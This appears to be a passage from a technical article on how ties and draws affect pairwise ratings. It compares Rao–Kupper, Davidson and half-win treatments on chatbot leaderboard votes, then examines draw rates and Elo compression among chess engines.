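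$$\ln L = \sum_{i \neq j} (w_{ij} + t_{ij}) \ln p_{ij} + T \ln(\theta^2 - 1)$$

Each ln p_ij equals ln γ_i − ln(γ_i + θγ_j). In the log-likelihood, the second term, which contains the opponent's strength, is multiplied by w_ij + t_ij, the number of times *i* did not lose to *j*. The matching term in Davidson's formula is multiplied by n_ij, which the schedule fixes in advance. Fitting the Rao–Kupper model therefore requires the results for each pair of systems, not just a single total for each system.

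How much a tie counts depends on the opponent's strength. In the derivative for system *i*, a win against *j* has weight 1 − p_ij, a tie has weight p_ji − p_ij and a loss has weight −(1 − p_ji). A tie is halfway between a win and a loss only if the two systems are equally strong. It is closer to a loss if the opponent is weaker and closer to a win if the opponent is stronger.

This can reverse a ranking. In the made-up example below, each pair of systems is compared 100 times, and X and Y are both much stronger than Z.

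| Match | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| X against Z | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| Y against Z | 56 | 40 | 4 |

Counting each tie as half a win, X has 50 + 75 = 125 points and Y has 50 + 76 = 126, so the half-win rule puts Y ahead by 3 Elo points. Davidson puts Y ahead by 4. Dropping the ties puts Y ahead by 50, because Y hardly ever loses to Z. But Rao–Kupper puts X ahead by 13. In that fit a tie with Z is worth about 0.3 of a win, so Y's 40 ties with Z add roughly 12 points instead of the 20 they add under the half-win rule. X has only 10 ties with Z, so it loses much less.

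With 100 comparisons per pair, all of these gaps except perhaps the one without ties are well within the margin of error. More data would not make the gaps agree. If every count were a hundred times larger, the four gaps would not change and their margins of error would shrink to a tenth. The two tie models disagree because neither fits these results well. A single tie parameter cannot give two similar systems tie rates of 10% and 40% against the same opponent.

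This kind of reversal can happen only when two systems have nearly equal points and different tie rates against opponents much weaker or stronger than themselves. Nearly equal scores are common near the top of a leaderboard.

### A tie is not a coin flip

A's lead of 14 points could be luck, and how likely that is depends on the error formula. The usual one for a percentage treats each comparison as a coin flip that comes out as 0 or 1. For a score of 52% over 1,000 comparisons it gives

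$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{1000}} = 0.0158, \qquad z = \frac{0.52 - 0.50}{0.0158} = 1.3$$

Here z is the lead measured in standard errors, and by convention a lead is statistically significant if z is about 1.96 or more. Two equal systems would produce a z of 1.3 or more, in either direction, about a fifth of the time, so this calculation gives no good evidence that A is better.

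But 600 of the results were not 0 or 1. They were exactly one half, almost on top of the average of 0.52, and so they add next to nothing to the spread. The variance is the average squared distance from 0.52:

$$0.22 \times 0.48^2 + 0.60 \times 0.02^2 + 0.18 \times 0.52^2 = 0.0996$$

The coin-flip formula gives a variance of 0.2496, two and a half times the actual 0.0996. With the actual variance, the standard error is √(0.0996/1000), or 0.0100, and z is 2.0. Equal systems would show a lead this large less than 5% of the time. This is only modest evidence of a difference, but the coin-flip formula would give a z of about 1.3, too low to distinguish the lead from chance.

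If A and B were equal, each decisive comparison would be a fair coin toss, and the difference between wins and losses over 400 of them would have a standard deviation of √400 = 20. The actual difference is 40, so z is again 2.0.

The other treatments agree on this point, even though they disagree about the size of the gap:

| Treatment | Gap | 95% margin | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-win rule, coin-flip errors | 14 | −8 to 35 | 1.3 |
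| Half-win rule, real spread | 14 | 0.3 to 28 | 2.0 |
| Rao–Kupper | 22 | 0.4 to 43 | 2.0 |
| Davidson | 35 | 1 to 69 | 2.0 |
| Ties dropped | 35 | 1 to 69 | 2.0 |

The coin-flip formula would be correct if the analyst had turned each tie into a win for one side by tossing a coin, the random division that the 1959 thesis mentions. Those 600 tosses would add noise that was not in the votes. It is easy to use the formula by mistake without noticing, because entering 520 wins and 480 losses into a standard Bradley–Terry program leaves out the fact that 600 of the results were ties.

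For evenly matched systems, the coin-flip margin is too wide by a factor of 1/√(1 − t), where t is the tie rate. The margin is 12% too wide when 20% of comparisons are ties, 58% too wide at the example's 60%, and more than twice the correct width at 80%.

The two-toss formula behind the half-win rule causes a different error if taken at face value. Edwards notes that it halves the variance, because each comparison counts as two observations. That is right if half the comparisons are ties. In the example, the formula gives a z of 1.8, which is still slightly too low. But at a tie rate of 20%, it makes the margins of error about a fifth too narrow, so differences that are only noise can look real. A safer method for a full leaderboard is to resample the votes at random, keeping ties as ties, refit the ratings each time and measure how much they vary.

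## Which treatment of ties fits chatbot votes best?

The best treatment of ties depends on whether the goal is to predict them or to rank chatbots. The plain Rao–Kupper and Davidson models are poor at predicting how often two chatbots will tie, and versions that give each pair its own tie threshold can halve the error. The choice of treatment made almost no difference to rankings near the top of the 2024 leaderboard. The case for dropping ties altogether depends on whether prompts cause them.

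### A tie threshold for each pair

A rating model with a single tie parameter must give the same tie rate to any two pairs with the same rating gap. Tie rates among Arena's pairs vary more than that, so Stoica and colleagues tested a larger family of rating models on 1,374,996 comparisons among 129 systems. Arena's users had compared 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs.

The team fitted 30 configurations: six versions of Bradley–Terry, twelve of Rao–Kupper and twelve of Davidson. The Bradley–Terry versions either counted ties as half-wins or dropped them. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions differed in how many parameters they used to model ties. Some configurations in each family also had covariance terms, which allow the same rating gap to give different win probabilities for different pairs.

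Giving every pair of models its own tie parameter would add 3,455 parameters. The average pair has only about 400 comparisons, so many of these parameters would fit noise. They would also be useless for pairs that nobody has compared yet.

The factored tie model is a compromise. Each system *i* has a short list of fitted numbers, g_i, and an equally long list of fixed numbers, φ_i. The tie parameter for a pair, on a logarithmic scale, is

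$$\eta_{ij} = g_i \cdot \phi_j + g_j \cdot \phi_i$$

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Each system's fitted numbers are weighted by its opponent's fixed ones. In the Rao–Kupper version, η is the natural logarithm of θ.

In a made-up example with two numbers per list, system A has fitted numbers (0.4, 0.1) and fixed numbers (0.9, 0.4), and system B has fitted numbers (0.2, 0.3) and fixed numbers (0.5, 0.8). A contributes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.28 and B contributes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.30. The threshold is their sum, 0.58, or about 101 Elo points. Two equally strong systems with that threshold would tie 28% of the time. A's contribution would change against another opponent, because that opponent has different fixed numbers.

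The fixed numbers are points on cosine curves, and a system's position in the data determines which points it gets. These numbers contain no information about the systems, but they let a few fitted numbers per system produce many different patterns of thresholds. The team also considered multiplying the two systems' contributions, but then a low value for one system would pull the pair's threshold down regardless of the other.

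*Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) later used the Rao–Kupper version to rank recommendation systems from artificially generated preferences.

### Ten numbers per system help, twenty hurt

The table shows the typical error in the predicted number of ties for a pair, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. The "fitted" columns measure the error on the votes used to fit the model. For the "held-out" columns, Stoica and colleagues fitted the model to 90% of the data and predicted the other 10%. None of these versions has covariance terms.

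| Numbers that describe ties | Rao–Kupper, fitted | Rao–Kupper, held-out | Davidson, fitted | Davidson, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all pairs | 103.5 | 67.4 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| 1 per system | 99.2 | 74.3 | 90.1 | 42.7 |
| 10 per system | 23.1 | 32.1 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| 20 per system | 16.8 | 66.4 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

Adding tie parameters nearly always improves the fit on the training votes. On held-out data, the Rao–Kupper error falls from 67.4 to 32.1 with ten tie parameters per system, then rises to 66.4 with twenty. The model with twenty overfits because it has 2,580 tie parameters across 129 systems for 3,455 pairs, enough to fit quirks of those pairs that do not carry over to others.

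The held-out data appears to consist of whole pairs, which is how Bakshi and colleagues, who repeated the test in 2026, describe it. The size of the errors also suggests this, because holding out a tenth of each pair's votes would have made the counts, and therefore the errors, about ten times smaller. The model therefore has to predict match-ups it has never seen. This is a hard test but a useful one, because new systems create new pairs all the time.

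The halved error should be read with caution because it comes from a single random split with roughly 345 held-out pairs, and the heavily sampled pairs dominate the average. The same paper also reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted shares of wins, ties and losses are from the actual ones (lower is better), with equal weight on every pair. Rao–Kupper's held-out divergence is 3.16 with one tie parameter, 3.17 with ten numbers per system and 4.14 with twenty. The improvement from ten numbers therefore seems to come from the pairs with many votes. Davidson's model improves on both measures, with its divergence falling from 3.28 to 2.95.

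Rao–Kupper with one number per system has 128 more parameters than the plain model, yet it fits its own training votes slightly worse. Its log loss, which penalizes a forecast for giving low probability to what happened, is 1.0106, against 1.0095 for the plain model. Adding parameters normally cannot worsen a model's fit to its training data, but it can here because the plain model is not a special case of the one-number version. The fixed numbers differ between systems, so no choice of the fitted numbers gives every pair the same threshold.

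Forecasting from only the overall shares of wins, losses and ties would give a log loss of about 1.055. Plain Rao–Kupper, with its ratings and single tie parameter, lowers this to 1.0095, and using ten tie numbers per system lowers it further to 1.0055. The second improvement is less than a tenth of the first, even on the votes used for fitting.

Of the two plain models, Rao–Kupper fits slightly better than Davidson on every row of the comparison with one tie parameter, but the difference disappears when each system has ten numbers.

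### A hundredfold improvement, on one measure

The paper's introduction and conclusion describe the gain on ties as "two orders of magnitude", while its abstract claims only a significantly better fit. The per-pair errors improve by far less than a hundredfold. With twenty numbers per system, the Rao–Kupper error falls about sixfold on the fitted votes, and the best held-out improvement is about twofold.

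The larger figure seems to come from an appendix in which Stoica and colleagues compare each system's shares of wins, losses and ties across all its opponents with the shares the models predict. Plain Rao–Kupper is off by roughly 1% to 10%, and the factored versions reduce those errors by one to two orders of magnitude.

That comparison uses the same votes as the fit, and a large gain on it is nearly automatic. Suppose a system ties in 40% of its votes against one opponent and 20% against another, with equally many votes against each. A model that predicts 30% for both matches the system's total exactly but is off by ten percentage points on each pair. Several free tie parameters per system make it easy to match every total this way, even if the predictions for individual pairs are poor.

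### The ranking barely moves

A model can predict ties better without ranking systems better. Stoica and colleagues compared the rankings from all 30 configurations using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way and −1 when they order every pair oppositely. The lowest value was 0.96, so any two rankings ordered at least 98% of the 8,256 possible pairs the same way and differed on at most about 165. The differences were mostly lower down, and the top systems kept their places across all the models the team charted, including the half-win rule, dropping ties, Rao–Kupper and Davidson.

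Any differences between the rankings came mainly from the covariance terms. When the team grouped the rankings by similarity, those with covariance terms separated from those without, and the treatment of ties mattered less.

This stability may partly reflect which systems were being compared in September 2024. The team put two of them, versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, in a tier of their own. Near-equal systems are easier to reorder, and dropping ties did reorder such systems on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard.

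Bakshi and colleagues came closest to replicating the framework. They refitted its covariance part to the public Arena log with the original code and tested it on held-out votes. It improved log loss by at most 0.0002 per vote and did worse than plain ratings on pairs absent from the training data. They did not test the factored ties. Their baseline was Davidson's model with one tie tendency per system, which is simpler than the factored version.

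Their own correction does better with only six extra parameters, which adjust the tie rate and the win odds for pairs of related systems, such as two versions of the same model. Overall, it lowers the log loss by about 0.001 per vote, from about 1.05, and nearly all of that gain comes from the tie adjustments. Among related systems, the tie adjustments alone improve the forecast of all three outcomes by 0.0063 per vote but don't improve the forecast of who wins a decisive comparison. The ranking hardly changes, with systems moving by 2.2 Elo points on average and 8 at most.

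*Polyrating* (2024), a paper on a rating system for AI evaluation, compares the basic treatments more directly. It puts them on the same scale by giving half of each predicted tie to each side, then measures how well each treatment predicts unseen comparisons. Davidson and Bradley–Terry performed almost identically, and Rao–Kupper did worst. The similarity makes sense if the Bradley–Terry fit used the half-win rule, because both fits then reproduce each system's total score, which Rao–Kupper's does not. Rao–Kupper was slightly better than Davidson at predicting the number of ties in another study but worse at predicting scores in this one, and neither result is a strong reason to prefer one of them for a leaderboard.

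### What happens when ratings ignore ties

Tang and colleagues tested the simpler idea of leaving both ratings unchanged after a tie. They used the three Arena datasets described earlier (text, web search and images) and four rating systems that update after every vote: Elo, an online form of Bradley–Terry, TrueSkill, and Glicko-2, a chess method that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.

They went through the votes in chronological order, using the current ratings to predict each result as a win, loss or tie before updating the ratings. For three of the rating systems, they predicted a tie whenever the two expected scores were within a chosen margin of each other. They tuned this margin on the first 5% of the votes with ties counted, then used the same margin when skipping ties, which if anything favours counting them.

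Accuracy here is the share of results predicted correctly, and ties remain in the test even when the ratings ignore them.

| Rating system | Search: ties counted | Search: ties skipped | Images: ties counted | Images: ties skipped | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.94% | 45.03% | 42.80% | 45.07% | 3.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, online | 46.28% | 47.29% | 46.96% | 47.46% | 1.1% |
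| Glicko-2 | 46.95% | 47.91% | 46.88% | 47.03% | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 46.86% | 46.90% | 47.17% | 47.45% | 0.5% |

The last column averages over all three datasets and two kinds of accuracy. The gains are relative, so the 1.1% for Bradley–Terry on images is about half a percentage point. Skipping ties helped in 11 of the 12 combinations of rating system and dataset. Dropping the same number of updates at random left accuracy unchanged, so the gain does not come simply from using fewer votes.

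Skipping ties gave a better combination of accuracy on ties and accuracy on wins and losses at every margin Tang and colleagues tested. They varied the margin because skipping ties could stretch the rating gaps, in which case the same margin would produce fewer predicted ties and more predicted winners.

They also report accuracy when the prediction has to name a winner. This is the better guide to ranking because it depends only on which system has the higher rating, and stretching the scale doesn't change that. The gain is smaller on this measure. For Bradley–Terry on text votes, accuracy rose from 60.85% to 61.30%, or about one more correct winner in every 220 decisive comparisons. For TrueSkill on images, it fell slightly.

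It is unclear how much of this applies to Arena's leaderboard. Arena refits all the votes together, while the Bradley–Terry version in the experiment updates one vote at a time, which makes the ratings noisier. The experiment also covers every system in each dataset, 55 of them for text, and does not report separate results for the leading ones. Skipping ties should matter less among the leading systems. With K at 32, an Elo tie between systems 200 points apart moves each rating by about 8 points, but a tie between systems 7 points apart, the gap between first and second place in November 2026, moves each by only 0.3. The gains must therefore come mostly from comparisons between unequal systems. A leading system also meets many weaker ones, so skipping ties could still change its rating.

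### Prompts that cannot separate two systems

Skipping ties can help if, as Tang and colleagues suggest, most ties come from the prompt. A simple model makes this precise. Suppose a share *q* of prompts cannot separate any two systems, so that every comparison on them is a tie. On the remaining prompts there is always a winner, and A beats B with the Bradley–Terry probability *p*. The three outcomes then have the probabilities

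$$P(A \text{ wins}) = (1-q)\,p, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = q, \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = (1-q)(1-p)$$

For *w* wins, *t* ties and *l* losses, the probability of the whole record is proportional to

$$q^{\,t}\,(1-q)^{\,w+l} \;\times\; p^{\,w}\,(1-p)^{\,l}$$

The part of the likelihood with *q* contains all the ties, and the part with *p* contains only wins and losses. The maximum likelihood estimate of *p* is therefore the share of decisive comparisons that A won, and dropping the ties loses no information about strength.

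The half-win rule is misleading here because it makes the gap between two systems depend on the prompts they were compared on. Suppose X and Y each win 70% of their decisive comparisons with Z, but half of the prompts in X's comparisons always produce ties, while only a fifth of those in Y's do. Under the half-win rule X leads Z by 70 points and Y leads Z by 115, although X and Y are equally good. Dropping ties puts both 147 points ahead. Arena picks the systems after the user has written the prompt, so at any one time all pairs should get a similar mix of prompts. But the mix can change over the years, so systems from different periods may have faced different mixes.

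### How strong is the evidence that prompts cause ties?

Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the sampled prompts for subjectivity as well as difficulty. Ties were 1.35 times as likely on the most objective prompts, such as questions with a single correct answer, as on prompts in general. This risk ratio is close to the 1.37 for the easiest prompts. Ties were less likely than usual on the most subjective prompts, and the grades in between made no clear difference.

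These effects are modest. If 35% of all comparisons are ties, a risk ratio of 1.37 means that about 48% of comparisons on the easiest prompts are ties, so users still picked a winner about half the time. No group of prompts in the study comes close to the 100% tie rate in the simple model.

The other evidence is the nearly flat tie rate, which falls by only 4% to 11% even at the widest rating gaps. If *q* is the same for every pair, the simple model predicts a flat tie rate. However, Davidson's model, in which ties become rarer as the gap grows, also predicts an almost flat rate for most gaps on a leaderboard. The table compares the two models with a mixture in which a quarter of prompts always produce a tie and the rest follow Davidson's model. In all three, equal systems tie 35% of the time.

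| Gap on the Davidson scale | Davidson only | A quarter of prompts always tie | All ties come from such prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 100 | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| 200 | 31.5% | 33.7% | 35.0% |
| 400 | 23.6% | 31.1% | 35.0% |

At a gap of 200 Elo points, Davidson alone predicts a 10% fall in the tie rate and the mixture predicts a 4% fall, both within the observed range of 4% to 11%. Tang and colleagues sorted the gaps by percentile, so it is unclear how many Elo points the widest gaps span. If they were closer to 300 points, Davidson alone would predict a fall of about 20%, and the flat curve would be much stronger evidence for the explanation based on prompts.

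Bakshi and colleagues found that related systems tie more often than unrelated ones. Prompts cannot explain this, because both kinds of pair get similar prompts. The difference also remains in most comparisons between pairs with equally close ratings. Pairs whose answers use similar wording tie more often as well, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.43. Some ties therefore depend on the pair, because similar systems give similar answers.

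Tang's datasets probably count "both are bad" votes as ties, and Chen and colleagues attribute much of the rise in those votes to stricter voters. No one seems to have repeated the tie-skipping experiment with "both are bad" votes separated from other ties.

### When dropping ties works, and when it doesn't

Dropping ties can be right even if no prompt always ends in a tie. Suppose that every answer is either right or wrong, and that a system of strength γ answers a prompt of difficulty δ correctly with probability γ/(γ + δ). Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, proposed this model for school tests in 1960. If only one answer is right, the user votes for it. Otherwise the result is a tie. Assuming that the two systems succeed or fail independently on a given prompt, the win odds are

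$$\frac{P(\text{only A is right})}{P(\text{only B is right})} = \frac{\gamma_A\,\delta}{\gamma_B\,\delta} = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_B}$$

Prompt difficulty affects how often the systems tie, but it cancels out of the win odds. In the example below, system A has strength 9 and system B has strength 4, and the prompts have three levels of difficulty.

| Prompt difficulty δ | A right | B right | Tie rate | Gap, ties dropped | Gap, half-win rule |
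|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easy) | 90% | 80% | 74% | 141 | 35 |
| 6 (medium) | 60% | 40% | 48% | 141 | 70 |
| 20 (hard) | 31% | 17% | 63% | 141 | 50 |

Under the half-win rule, the gap between A and B doubles from the easy to the medium prompts, even though the systems stay the same. If the analyst drops the ties, the fitted gap is 141 points at every difficulty, which is a strong argument for dropping them when the aim is to measure ability. A user who wants to know how much difference switching from B to A would make on everyday prompts may still prefer the half-win figure, because the difference on easy prompts is small.

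The argument fails when two systems succeed and fail on the same prompts, as near-copies tend to. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive comparisons with the 8-billion version, a gap of about 105 Elo points. Bakshi and colleagues calculate from the two systems' results against shared opponents that it should have won 60.3%, a gap of about 73 points. Across families of systems, they also found that when two related systems don't tie, the better one wins more often than the ratings predict. For two versions of the same model, the gap in direct votes is 1.37 times the predicted gap if the analyst drops ties and 1.19 times under the half-win rule. Dropping ties therefore makes this error larger, but only about a tenth of Arena votes are between related systems, and the overall ranking barely changes.

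A better model would let the tie rate depend on the prompt. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) describes a Rao–Kupper model in which software estimates both the ratings and the tie parameter from the prompt's text. Prompts that nearly every system handles well would get a high tie parameter, and a tie on them would count for little. A second version handles "both are bad" votes by adding an imaginary bad system with a fixed rating of zero, so that such votes become more likely as the two real systems' ratings fall. Unlike ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings, these ratings have an absolute meaning, because a higher rating predicts fewer "both are bad" votes as well as more wins.

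## Why do strong chess engines draw so often, and what does it do to their ratings?

Strong chess engines (programs that choose chess moves) often draw because chess appears to be a draw with best play. From an even position, one side can win only if the other makes a serious mistake, and stronger engines make fewer of them. The draws pull every score towards 50%, which brings the best engines' ratings closer together.

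### A win needs a mistake larger than the drawing margin

A player can be somewhat worse off and still draw. The gap between an even position and a lost one is called the drawing margin. Lc0 (2023), the project behind the engine Leela Chess Zero, adopted a unit for measuring it, in which an evaluation of +1.00 means that White has a 50% chance of winning. Stockfish's *Useful data* describes the same convention for Stockfish, which is at or near the top of most rating lists. The normal starting position without one of Black's edge pawns is worth about +1.00, so a player must make errors worth roughly a pawn, net of the opponent's errors, before the opponent is as likely as not to win.

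In a rough model, two equal players draw more often as they become more accurate. The model sums all the errors in a game, in pawns, with White's and Black's counting in opposite directions. The total varies from game to game along a normal curve centred on zero, and a side wins only if the total favours it by more than one pawn. As accuracy improves and the standard deviation of the total falls from two pawns to one and then to half a pawn, the share of games drawn rises from 38% to 68% and then to 95%.

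Laskos tried something similar with real engines in *Ways to avoid "Draw Death" in Computer Chess*. Each match had 1,000 games, all starting from almost perfectly level endgames. Stockfish won 297 games, drew 702 and lost 1 against an early version of Zurichess, which was about as good as a strong amateur. But it won only 8, drew 988 and lost 4 against Stockfish 7, which was about 120 Elo points weaker than it in full games.

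Laskos concluded that strength itself produces the draws. Another forum member objected that the two Stockfish versions might differ much less in endgames than in full games. In full games, a 120-point lead means a score of about 67%, and an engine with that score can't draw more than about 67% of its games. The objection is fair for the 98.8% draw rate, and the gap between the players also differs greatly between the two matches.

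A better comparison keeps the gap between the engines near zero and changes only the speed of play. The Stockfish project has such data from matches in which Stockfish 17 gave the older Stockfish 14 extra time. The games started from ordinary three-move openings.

- At the faster speed, Stockfish 17 had 10 seconds per game and Stockfish 14 had 60, plus small increments per move. Stockfish 17 finished 5 points behind.
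- At the slower speed, they had 60 and 480 seconds. Stockfish 17 finished 7 points ahead.

The engines played each opening twice with colours swapped, and they split the points in 79% of these game pairs at the faster speed and 92% at the slower. At most 89% of the fast games and 96% of the slow ones were draws. These limits assume that every split pair was two draws, but some were probably one win each.

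### Draw rates on the public lists

Several volunteers publish engine rating lists, and the draw rates they report for strong engines differ widely, mainly because they test under different conditions. The blitz list of CCRL (2026), one of the oldest groups, covers 2,782 programs of all strengths. Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* tested Stockfish 18 in fast games in February 2026, first against nine weaker engines and then against Leela. Stefan Pohl, who runs the SPCC site, starts games from unbalanced openings, which reduce draws. His *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist* (Pohl, 2026) was a round robin among 16 of the strongest engines, and his *VLTC Stockfish testing* (Pohl, 2026) gave Stockfish 19 about ten times as long to think.

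| Test | Date | Games | Time per player | Who played | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL blitz | May 2026 | 1,961,809 | 2 min + 1 s a move | 2,782 programs | 45.9% |
| Schröder | Feb 2026 | 27,000 | short | Stockfish 18 against nine weaker engines | 62.1% |
| Schröder | Feb 2026 | 3,000 | short | Stockfish 18 against Leela | 73.2% |
| Pohl, unbalanced openings | Jan 2026 | 120,000 | 3 min + 1 s a move | 16 top engines | 49.5% |
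| Pohl, unbalanced openings | Nov 2026 | 27,000 | 30 min + 5 s a move | Stockfish 19 against nine others, mostly Stockfish versions | 63.4% |

The two Pohl tests fit the idea that more thinking time means more draws, but only loosely, because the opponents and the exact set of openings also changed. CCRL's figure is low because most of its programs are far weaker than the top engines and make plenty of losing mistakes. CCRL adjusts its time limits to a fixed reference processor, an Intel i7-4770K, so a faster computer doesn't let its engines compute more. Pohl uses current 16-core laptops, which compute more in the same clock time.

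Schröder's matches are the best place to see what the opponent's strength does, since one engine played all of them on the same list.

| Opponent of Stockfish 18 | Stockfish 18's score | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| Leela | 50.7% | 73.2% |
| Reckless | 54.5% | 70.5% |
| Obsidian | 61.8% | 66.0% |
| Caissa | 66.8% | 59.2% |
| Berserk | 70.6% | 52.6% |

The draw rate is 20 percentage points lower against an opponent about 150 Elo points weaker than against a near-equal one. The rating gap explains almost all of this drop. When Davidson's tie parameter is fitted separately to each of the ten matches, the implied draw rate between equal engines stays between 69% and 74%. On Arena, by contrast, the tie rate hardly depends on the rating gap.

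An engine's draw rate also depends on the test. On the February 2026 list by SCCT (2026), Stockfish 18 scored 62%, close to its 63.8% in Schröder's nine matches, but it drew 73% of its games, compared with 62% in Schröder's matches, so it must have lost only about 1.5%. Openings probably explain part of the difference. Schröder doesn't name the openings, but White won ten times as often as Black in the Leela match, so they may have favoured White somewhat.

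Draw rates are highest when engines play from level openings with long thinking times and powerful hardware. Laskos points to a match between top engines on many processor cores, run by Graham Banks of CCRL around the time of Stockfish 8, in which more than 90% of games were draws. A format called Armageddon, which counts a draw as a win for Black, did not work well for Lc0 from the normal starting position because White's winning chances between strong engines were too slim.

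Draws are even more common in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may combine engine analysis with their own judgement. Decisive games still happen in the qualifying rounds of the world championship, but nearly every game in a final is a draw.

### Why more draws shrink the gaps

If a share *d* of the games are draws, the stronger engine can at best win all the others. Its score is then 1 − *d*/2, which limits the Elo gap to

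$$\text{largest gap} = 400 \log_{10} \frac{2 - d}{d}$$

| Draws | Largest possible gap in Elo points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 191 |
| 62% | 139 |
| 73% | 96 |
| 90% | 35 |
| 95% | 17 |

In a match with 95% draws, an engine that never loses a game is still only 17 points ahead.

Real gaps are smaller than these limits, and they shrink as play improves. In the one-pawn model, if engine A has an advantage of 0.2 pawns in average net error, with a standard deviation of one pawn, it wins 21.2% of games, loses 11.5% and leads by 34 Elo points. If both engines halve all their errors, the advantage falls to 0.1 pawns and the standard deviation to half a pawn. A then wins 3.6% of games, loses 1.4% and leads by 8 points. Its accuracy relative to its opponent is unchanged. It is a clearer favourite in decisive games, because its ratio of wins to losses has risen from 1.8 to 2.6, but it has lost three quarters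 of its Elo lead.

Stockfish 17's equal-time matches against Stockfish 14 follow this pattern. In games from the book of ordinary openings, Stockfish 17 led by 108 points at 10 seconds per game but by only 72 at 60 seconds. Yet at the faster speed it won 31 game pairs for each one it lost, and at the slower speed it won 103.

The same improvement also adds fewer rating points when play is stronger. The Stockfish project estimates that making the program 1% faster adds 2.1 points in its fast test games and 1.4 in its slower ones. In another of its experiments, 20% more thinking time added 33 to 38 points to Stockfish 7's rating, depending on the opening book, and about 25 to Stockfish 15's.

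It is unclear whether engines really get closer in slower games or the rating scale only makes it look that way. The Stockfish project measures a gap by how much extra time the weaker engine needs to draw level. By that measure, Stockfish 14 fell further behind in slower games, needing about 16 times as long, compared with 6 times in fast games. The 16 seems to be an extrapolation, because the longest handicap in the published data is eightfold. Extra time may also help less when an engine already has plenty, so a bigger multiple doesn't prove a bigger gap. Laskos argues that the engines do get closer, because it takes more games to tell them apart at long time limits. Both views have some support, since the stronger engine can win a larger share of the decisive games even when there are far fewer of them.

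Larry Kaufman, who worked on the engine Komodo, describes a rating scale without the compression in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* (2021). The scale, called WILO for wins and losses, ignores draws, and Kaufman notes that it doesn't contract with longer thinking time and may even expand. Using it is the same as dropping ties on an AI leaderboard.

The compression also shows up when rating lists are compared. De Billoëz (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, asked how Stockfish 17.1 could have almost 3,800 points at blitz and about 3,600 at a slower speed, and suspected that one list was wrong. John Kominek, who runs his own engine experiments, replied that the lists are separate pools of players, so their absolute numbers can't be compared. The gaps between ratings within a list are meaningful, and longer games shrink them because the engines make fewer mistakes. On the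 March 2026 list in *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026) for games of 10 minutes plus 5 seconds a move, the engine in 4th place was only 24 points above the one in 18th, and each of those two ratings had a margin of error of 11 points.

Kominek also made each version of Stockfish play itself with more and more computation per move and linked the results into a rating curve. Stockfish 10 and 11 climbed past 4,000 points, while versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off around 3,600. These ratings put the older versions hundreds of points ahead, although Kominek has no doubt that Stockfish 15.1 would crush Stockfish 10 in a direct match with equal computation. His explanation is that the newer versions could always secure a draw in some of the openings, even against a much stronger copy of themselves, which limited the rating gain at every step. He was describing a three-year-old experiment from memory, but he rightly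 concluded that ratings from separate chains of matches aren't comparable without plenty of direct games between the chains.

### Gaps that do not add up

Elo gaps are supposed to add up, but those between strong engines often don't. In *Add normalized game pair Elo to stats*, a discussion that vondele (2024) started on Stockfish's development site, the Leela developer Naphthalin described the typical pattern. Engine A might lead engine C by 80 points and engine B might lead C by 50, but when A and B play each other, A leads by only 10 points instead of 30.

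The one-pawn model produces almost exactly this. Suppose the net error has a standard deviation of half a pawn, so equal engines draw 95% of their games. If A's average advantage over B is 0.1 pawns and B's over C is 0.5, then A's over C is 0.6.

| Match | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3.6% | 95.0% | 1.4% | 8 |
| B against C | 15.9% | 84.0% | 0.1% | 55 |
| A against C | 21.2% | 78.7% | 0.1% | 74 |

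The advantages in pawns add up, but the Elo gaps don't. A is 8 points above B and B is 55 above C, which adds up to 63, but A is 74 above C. C's errors often bring it close to the edge of the drawing margin, so another 0.1 pawns of accuracy from its opponent turns many draws into wins. Games between A and B hardly ever get near that edge, so the same 0.1 pawns rarely changes the result. A is therefore 19 points better than B when both are measured against C, but only 8 points better when they play each other.

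A rating program has to give each engine a single rating. If all three pairs play equally often and draws count as half a win, A is rated about 12 points above B. Adding more weak opponents would widen that lead without either engine changing, so the gap between first and second place on an engine list depends partly on which other engines are on it.

Naphthalin thinks one number per engine is probably not enough. The model behind Leela's draw predictions uses two, roughly the average size of an engine's inaccuracies and how much they vary.

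### Which tie model fits engine games?

Engine testers have argued about tie models for years, partly because their rating programs have different ones built in. BayesElo, a free program by the computer scientist Rémi Coulom, uses the Rao–Kupper model. *Bayesian Elo Rating* describes two settings besides the ratings. The eloAdvantage setting is the value of playing White, about 33 points, and eloDraw controls how likely draws are. Coulom set the defaults by fitting them to 29,610 games from an amateur engine tournament. Four lower-division engines that he lists as examples drew only 13% to 19% of their games.

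In *Derivation of bayeselo formula* (August 2012), Shawul fitted three models to games from CCRL and CEGT, another large testing group. One was Glenn–David, the threshold model with a normal curve instead of the logistic one. He compared predicted and actual results using a chi-squared statistic, where a lower value means a closer fit.

| Model | CCRL games | CEGT games |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 692 | 628 |
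| Glenn–David | 748 | 777 |
| Rao–Kupper | 1,079 | 1,432 |

These figures come from testing each model on the same games used to fit it. Shawul then fitted each model to nine tenths of the games and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times, for fast and slow games from both groups. Davidson again clearly beat Rao–Kupper but only narrowly beat Glenn–David. Coulom, whose own program had come last, wrote a paper on the work with Shawul, but they never published it.

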